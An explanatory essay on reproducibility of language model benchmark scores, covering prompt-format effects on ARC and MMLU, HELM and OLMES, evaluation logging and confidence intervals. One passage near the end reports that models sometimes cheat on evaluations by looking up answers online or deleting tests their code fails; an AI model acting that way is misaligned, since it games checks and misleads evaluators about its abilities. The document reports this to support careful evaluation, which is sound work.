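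*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reported two ARC-Challenge scores for Mixtral-8x7B, 59.7% without solved examples and 85.8% with 25, but didn't name the prompt format for either. The paper apparently switched formats from one table to the next, and most of the 26-point difference probably comes from the switch rather than from the solved examples. Biderman and colleagues couldn't reproduce the higher score in the cloze format, but got results consistent with it in the MMLU-style format, which lists the answer options. Borchmann found that the lower score fits the cloze format, which gave 59.9% in a new run, compared with 83.3% when the options were listed.

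Llama 2 70B's ARC-Challenge score also changed, from 57.4% in the paper that introduced it to 85.3% in the Llama 3 model card, where Meta listed it for comparison. Borchmann's cloze run gave exactly 57.4%, which suggests that the original paper used the cloze format. It is possible to infer which format a developer used only because the two formats give such different scores on ARC.

Meta has since become more open about this. In its notes on Llama 3.1, Meta explains that for ARC-Challenge it gives the base models 25 solved examples and all the answer options, and compares the probabilities of the answer letters. It also published its evaluation data and instructions for closely reproducing some of the scores with the harness. For rival models, though, Meta reports the developer's score when it is higher than the one Meta measured under comparable settings. This favors the rivals, but it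 puts results from different code in the same table.

### Developers' scores against HELM's

In May 2024, Mai and Liang of Stanford compared developers' MMLU scores with scores from a common procedure. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* tested 25 models on all 57 subjects, with the same five solved examples per subject, and required each model to write the letter of its answer. Most scores were close to the developers' own, and the largest gap was 5.0 points.

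All eight API-only models scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 open models, 16 were within 2 points of the reported score, and 13 scored higher than reported. Claude 2.1 was 0.9 points above Mixtral-8x22B in the reported scores but 4.3 points below it in HELM.

One explanation is that companies choose prompts that raise their own models' scores. Another is that HELM's prompts worked poorly with the closed models. Anthropic's API rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2, so Mai and Liang had to reformat it, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

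Mai and Liang also describe a case in which the developer did disclose its method. Google advertised a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra next to GPT-4's score. Gemini's score came from an elaborate procedure in which the model reasons in writing before answering, while GPT-4's came from ordinary prompting with five examples. With ordinary prompting, Gemini Ultra got 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

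### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

Much of the best-known evidence on prompt sensitivity is old. The 2026 survey *EvalSafetyGap* still relies on an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's accuracy varied with prompt format by a median of 6.4 points per task, and by up to 56. Experiments from 2026 on newer models have more mixed results.

The best evidence that models have become less sensitive to prompt wording comes from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three conditions on 1,037 questions: no special prompt, a prompt telling the model to act as an expert, and a prompt prescribing a format. The scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each varied by less than a point. But all three models got about 98% of the questions right, which leaves little room for a prompt to help and suggests that few questions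 were near the limit of their ability. The five other models tested also showed no significant differences, which is harder to explain this way.

*Brittlebench* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that leading models were sensitive to prompts in much the same way as smaller open ones, and that the variation was large enough to reorder leaderboards. Spelling mistakes alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%. Because spelling mistakes are errors rather than reasonable formatting choices, this figure is better evidence of robustness than of how much results vary between evaluators who choose different sensible formats.

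A benchmark's standard prompt can make a model look much less capable than it is. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on yes-or-no legal questions, about half of which have "yes" as the right answer. Under the standard prompt, which includes solved examples, the model said "yes" 98.7% of the time, so it must have got nearly half of the questions wrong. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it said "yes" 45.5% of the time and answered 143 of 154 questions correctly. Four other classification tasks showed the same fault under the standard prompt, but tasks that required applying a rule with several parts did not.

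The same prompt change can also help one model and hurt another. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), an engineering test, changing the prompt format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. Gemini still had the lower error, but it rose from a third of Claude's to two-thirds.

Small models are still sensitive to prompt format. *dQwen3.5* (2026) changed only the markers around the code in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and scores moved by up to 6.2 points. The smaller models gained the most from the new markers, while the largest ones lost points. The paper describes the models' relative standing as broadly unchanged, which is fair, although some close pairs swapped places. After 50 billion tokens of training, dQwen3-1.7B scored 30.4% and dQwen3.5-2B scored 34.2% with the standard markers, but with the new ones dQwen3-1.7B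 led by 35.4% to 34.4%.

The effect persists, but it has become harder to predict. A leading model may be unaffected by the wording of one benchmark's prompt but fail almost completely with some wordings of another's. None of these experiments repeats the comparison of cloze and MMLU-style formats on a leading closed model, and outsiders mostly lack the token probabilities for such models.

### Models tuned to a leaderboard's format

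A developer who knows which format a leaderboard uses can train a model for it. Anyone could look up the Open LLM Leaderboard's formats, because the harness is open source. On ARC's Challenge set, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 11 points lower in the MMLU-style format than in the cloze format. If a leaderboard used the MMLU-style format, a model like it could probably gain about 11 points by learning to answer with letters, without learning any more science. Most readers of the leaderboard would take the higher score to mean that the model knew more.

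It is hard to define a neutral prompt format for chat models. Developers train them for particular kinds of prompt, so using the same prompt for every model puts some at a disadvantage, while using a separate prompt for each may make the test easier for some than for others.

Running the same questions in a second format can at least show that a score depends heavily on the format. Qwen 14B scored 39 points higher on ARC-Challenge when the prompt included the answer options, the largest gain among the 12 models Borchmann tested. Training on many questions with lettered answers could explain the gain, but Borchmann didn't investigate the cause, and the scores alone can't show whether Qwen's developers were targeting a benchmark.

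## The recommended practices and how later evaluation work took them up

### Prompts, code and version numbers

Biderman and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact prompts behind a score and, if possible, the full evaluation code, with a link to the commit (the saved version of the code) that produced the score. They also recommend that researchers give all models in a comparison the same prompts, unless there is a good reason to vary them, and disclose how much prompt engineering they did.

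They also advise against copying scores from other papers unless the researcher can confirm that the same code produced them. Researchers who have to copy a score should clearly mark it as copied.

In the harness, a benchmark's configuration file already documents most of the procedure. Each task also has a version number, which its maintainers raise whenever a change affects scores, and the harness reports it with the results. But this number covers only the task. The tokenization problem that users reported with LLaMA in 2023 was probably in the code that wraps the model, so the task version wouldn't have revealed it. A paper should therefore also give the harness version.

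For the 2024 version, Biderman and colleagues checked whether the papers behind twelve new model architectures had used the harness. Some hadn't, but many of those still reported important details, such as using the same tokenizer for every model when comparing perplexity. The 2024 version adds that shared evaluation code isn't enough to compare architectures, because the models may have been trained on different data.

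Two years later, most published results still lacked basic details. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models from papers, leaderboards and evaluation logs, in 31 formats. Averaged over those formats, only 23% of results included the temperature and 27% included the platform that ran the model. Counting every result equally, only 2% included the platform. Some of these gaps may come from how contributors collected the data, but the original leaderboards often omitted the details too. The project follows directly from EleutherAI's work. It cites the harness paper, and Stella Biderman is a co-author.

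For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the prompt and the model's name describe even less of the setup, because an agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, an agent benchmark, using two versions of Claude Opus. Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both models, but it substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

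Government bodies have since given similar advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guide tells them to number the versions of their evaluations and to record the commit, prompt templates, settings, model version and provider. Its bibliography doesn't list the harness paper, so the Network probably arrived at these practices separately. The guide builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced that draft in January 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

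The Network is less strict than Biderman and colleagues about using the same prompts. It wants identical scoring for all models, but allows different prompts if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about its abilities. To keep prompt tuning from inflating scores, evaluators should tune on one part of a benchmark and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This leaves very few questions for the final score on a small benchmark such as HumanEval, where only 33 to 49 of the 164 problems would remain.

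### OLMES and the search for a common standard

Two papers can fully document their evaluation setups and still use different ones. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tried to standardize the setup for ten multiple-choice benchmarks in *OLMES*, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMES* cites the harness paper among the work it builds on.

Gu and colleagues first collected ARC-Challenge scores from six papers, model cards and leaderboards. The table shows the range they found for five models and each model's score under OLMES, in per cent.

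| Model | Published scores | OLMES | Format behind the OLMES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 42.4 to 47.9 | 49.7 | Cloze |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.2 to 53.7 | 54.2 | Cloze |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.8 to 67.6 | 67.3 | MMLU-style |
| Mistral 7B | 54.9 to 60.0 | 78.6 | MMLU-style |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 to 78.6 | 79.3 | MMLU-style |

Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B looked about equally good on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where they scored 59.4% and 60.2%. In Meta's model card for Llama 3, they were 11 points apart, at 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta listed the answer options.

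OLMES fixes the wording of each prompt and gives every model the same five solved examples. Gu and colleagues picked these by hand from the training questions, checking their quality and balancing the correct answers across the answer letters. They also put a space before each letter in the list of options, so most tokenizers produce the same token for a letter in the list as in the answer the model has to predict.

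For the cloze format, OLMES prescribes a normalization method for each benchmark:

- Mutual information for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, whose answers often contain unusual phrases such as "Whirlpool bath".
- Division by the number of characters for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and MMLU.
- No normalization for BoolQ and WinoGrande. BoolQ's answers are just "yes" and "no", and dividing by length slightly favours "yes" because it has one more letter.

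These choices rest partly on which method gave 15 open models the highest scores. On MMLU, mutual information gave the highest scores for eight models and character length for seven, but Gu and colleagues chose character length because it needs less computation. Choosing a method by its scores is weak, because a higher score doesn't prove that the method measures better. It probably did little harm here, since the prescribed method came within about a point of the best one on every benchmark.

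The most consequential OLMES rule is to run each model in both the cloze and the MMLU-style question formats and report the higher score. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored close to chance in the MMLU-style format but did better in the cloze format. Llama 3 70B, the strongest model, scored 93.7% in the MMLU-style format and 69.0% in the cloze format. Gu and colleagues also tracked one of the institute's own models on MMLU during training. Its score in the MMLU-style format stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative.

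Because OLMES takes the higher of a model's two scores, its tables can compare one model's cloze score with another's MMLU-style score. This is more defensible than mixing formats by accident, because all models follow the same rule and no developer gets to choose. The rule still affects the gaps between models, since a model can jump ahead just by learning to answer with letters. It also adds a small upward bias for models that do about equally well in both formats, because chance then helps decide which score counts.

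OLMES covers only multiple-choice questions and base models. The Allen Institute has kept using and extending it for its models, including the Olmo 3 family of November 2025. But the 31 formats in Batzner and colleagues' collection suggest the wider field is still far from a common standard.

The Open LLM Leaderboard had served as an informal standard because it ran thousands of open models through the same code. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks with six harder ones, including GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The new version still used the harness. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025.

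### Publishing outputs and reading them

Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to publish the models' outputs as well as their scores. Others can then try a different scoring rule or run a significance test without paying to rerun the models. Published outputs also preserve some evidence about an API model after its owner withdraws it.

Researchers should read a small batch of outputs before starting a full run, because bugs are common and often easy to see in the text. The harness's `--limit` option allows this by restricting a run to a few questions, and `--log_samples` saves the result for each question.

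Batzner and colleagues created a shared format for such records. One file holds the scores, the settings and who ran the evaluation, and an optional second file holds the individual prompts and outputs. Converters translate logs into this format from the harness, HELM and Inspect (the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software). The database can hold conflicting scores for the same model, such as those behind the 2023 dispute over LLaMA-65B, along with the details that distinguish them.

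Batzner and colleagues then used the format to check whether they could reproduce HELM's published results for three models on fourteen benchmarks. Comparing individual answers turned up problems that an average would have hidden:

- On one benchmark, the official run and the new run had used entirely different questions, although the instructions were the same. The data-processing software had changed the order of the rows.
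- On another, the official outputs of EleutherAI's Pythia models were empty and had scored zero. The new run produced actual text and low but non-zero scores.
- On a third, about 92% of the scores for individual answers matched, which fits ordinary randomness in the models' output.

The empty outputs are a good reason to read samples, because someone who saw only the zeros could easily have concluded that Pythia was bad at the task. But even with the shared format, researchers can't always explain a mismatch if the original evaluators didn't record how they ran the model.

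The International Network makes much the same recommendations. It advises evaluators to start with small runs, keep full logs using software such as Inspect, and read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. It adds a reason to read transcripts: models sometimes cheat, for instance by finding answers online or deleting a test that their code fails, and a score alone wouldn't reveal this. This reason matters more for agents than for the multiple-choice tests in the harness paper.

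Future models may train on published questions and answers and then score higher without being more capable, a problem these recommendations don't fully resolve. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, but outsiders then can't check the evaluation in the way Biderman and colleagues want. A reasonable compromise might be to publish everything for benchmarks that are already public and give only selected reviewers access to the rest.

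### Reporting uncertainty

The harness reports a standard error with most scores. For accuracy, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / (n − 1))

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. GPT-NeoX-20B got 38.0% of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions right, so its standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 1,171), or 0.0142, and the interval is ±2.78 percentage points. For measures without a simple formula, the harness uses bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the original set, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies.

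The interval depends heavily on the number of questions. For a model that gets half of them right, it looks like this:

| Benchmark | Questions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | ±7.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA | 198 | ±7.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | ±2.9 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | ±0.8 points |

If an evaluator followed the Network's rule of thumb and kept only 33 to 49 HumanEval problems for the final score, the interval would widen to between ±14 and ±17 points. According to the guide, though, the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages.

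Comparing two models calls for a different calculation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is a guide to such statistics for researchers, built around a comparison of two models on three benchmarks, including HumanEval. Suppose two models each solve about half of HumanEval, and the first solves 14 problems that the second misses, while the second solves 3 that the first misses. The first model leads by 11 problems, or 6.7 points. Because both models attempted the same problems and had the same result on most of them, they can be compared problem by problem. This gives an interval of ±4.8 points for the gap, so the lead is statistically significant. Treating the two scores as unrelated would widen the interval to ±10.8 points, and the lead could then easily be chance. The problem-by-problem comparison needs each model's result on every question, which is another reason to publish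 those results.

The harness's standard error covers only the sampling of questions and leaves out two other sources of variation.

Even at temperature zero, a model's answers can differ between runs because of how the provider groups requests for processing. Biderman and colleagues use ten runs of GPQA as an example of how to measure this variation. Ten runs of GPQA Diamond produce 1,980 answers to only 198 questions. If the model gives the same answers every time, the extra runs add no information and the interval stays at ±7.0 points. Treating the answers as 1,980 separate questions would shrink it to ±2.2, which would be right only if every answer were a coin flip.

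The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, separate a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Repeated runs may be enough for a fixed benchmark, because the choice of questions doesn't add uncertainty. An estimate of general accuracy, which is usually what readers care about, must also account for uncertainty from that choice. The report recommends a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. NIST tested this approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and in many cases the approach measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

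The other source is the prompt. BigScience built a modified version of the harness that could run a benchmark with many prompt templates. Most papers from the project then reported the spread of scores across prompts instead of a single number. The harness now supports this directly, but Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that few others have adopted the practice. One reason is probably that ten prompts take ten times as many runs.

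If a benchmark has more than 1,500 questions, OLMES generally tests models on only 1,000 of them. Gu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that prompt format affects scores more than the missing questions do. That is fair when comparing scores from different setups, but OLMES fixes the prompt, so the larger sampling error from using fewer questions can matter when two models have similar scores.

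### Whose procedure becomes the default

When several versions of a benchmark are in use, the harness's maintainers have to choose one. The 2024 version's convention was to follow the benchmark's own paper where possible. The 2026 version has a priority list that puts widespread agreement among people who train language models first, followed by the benchmark's official code, agreement among people who evaluate models, and finally the maintainers' own preference among the common versions. EleutherAI's instructions for contributors use the same order.

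The reasons for this order are mostly practical. People will compare scores across papers whatever the maintainers advise, so it does less harm if the harness uses the procedure that most papers use. The order is also partly historical, because EleutherAI had to copy OpenAI's procedures for its early comparisons with GPT-3. For benchmarks that predate prompting, official code is often little help.

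But the 2026 version also criticizes developers for evaluating their own models, and the priority list gives those developers the most influence over how the harness tests their models. They share an interest in procedures that produce high scores. ARC-Challenge shows how developers can come to adopt such procedures. As models improved, OpenAI and Meta moved to the format that gives strong models higher scores, and Gu and colleagues point out that both formats were called "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

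In this case the developers were probably right, since the new format is a better test of a strong model. Agreement among competitors is harder to manipulate than one company's choice, because a prompt that suits only one of them is unlikely to become standard. The bigger danger is a change that inflates all their scores equally and makes progress look faster than it is. Keeping the old procedure available under a separate name would at least let readers see how much of a jump in scores came from the new format. The maintainers don't seem to apply the list mechanically, since the harness's default for ARC is still the cloze format.
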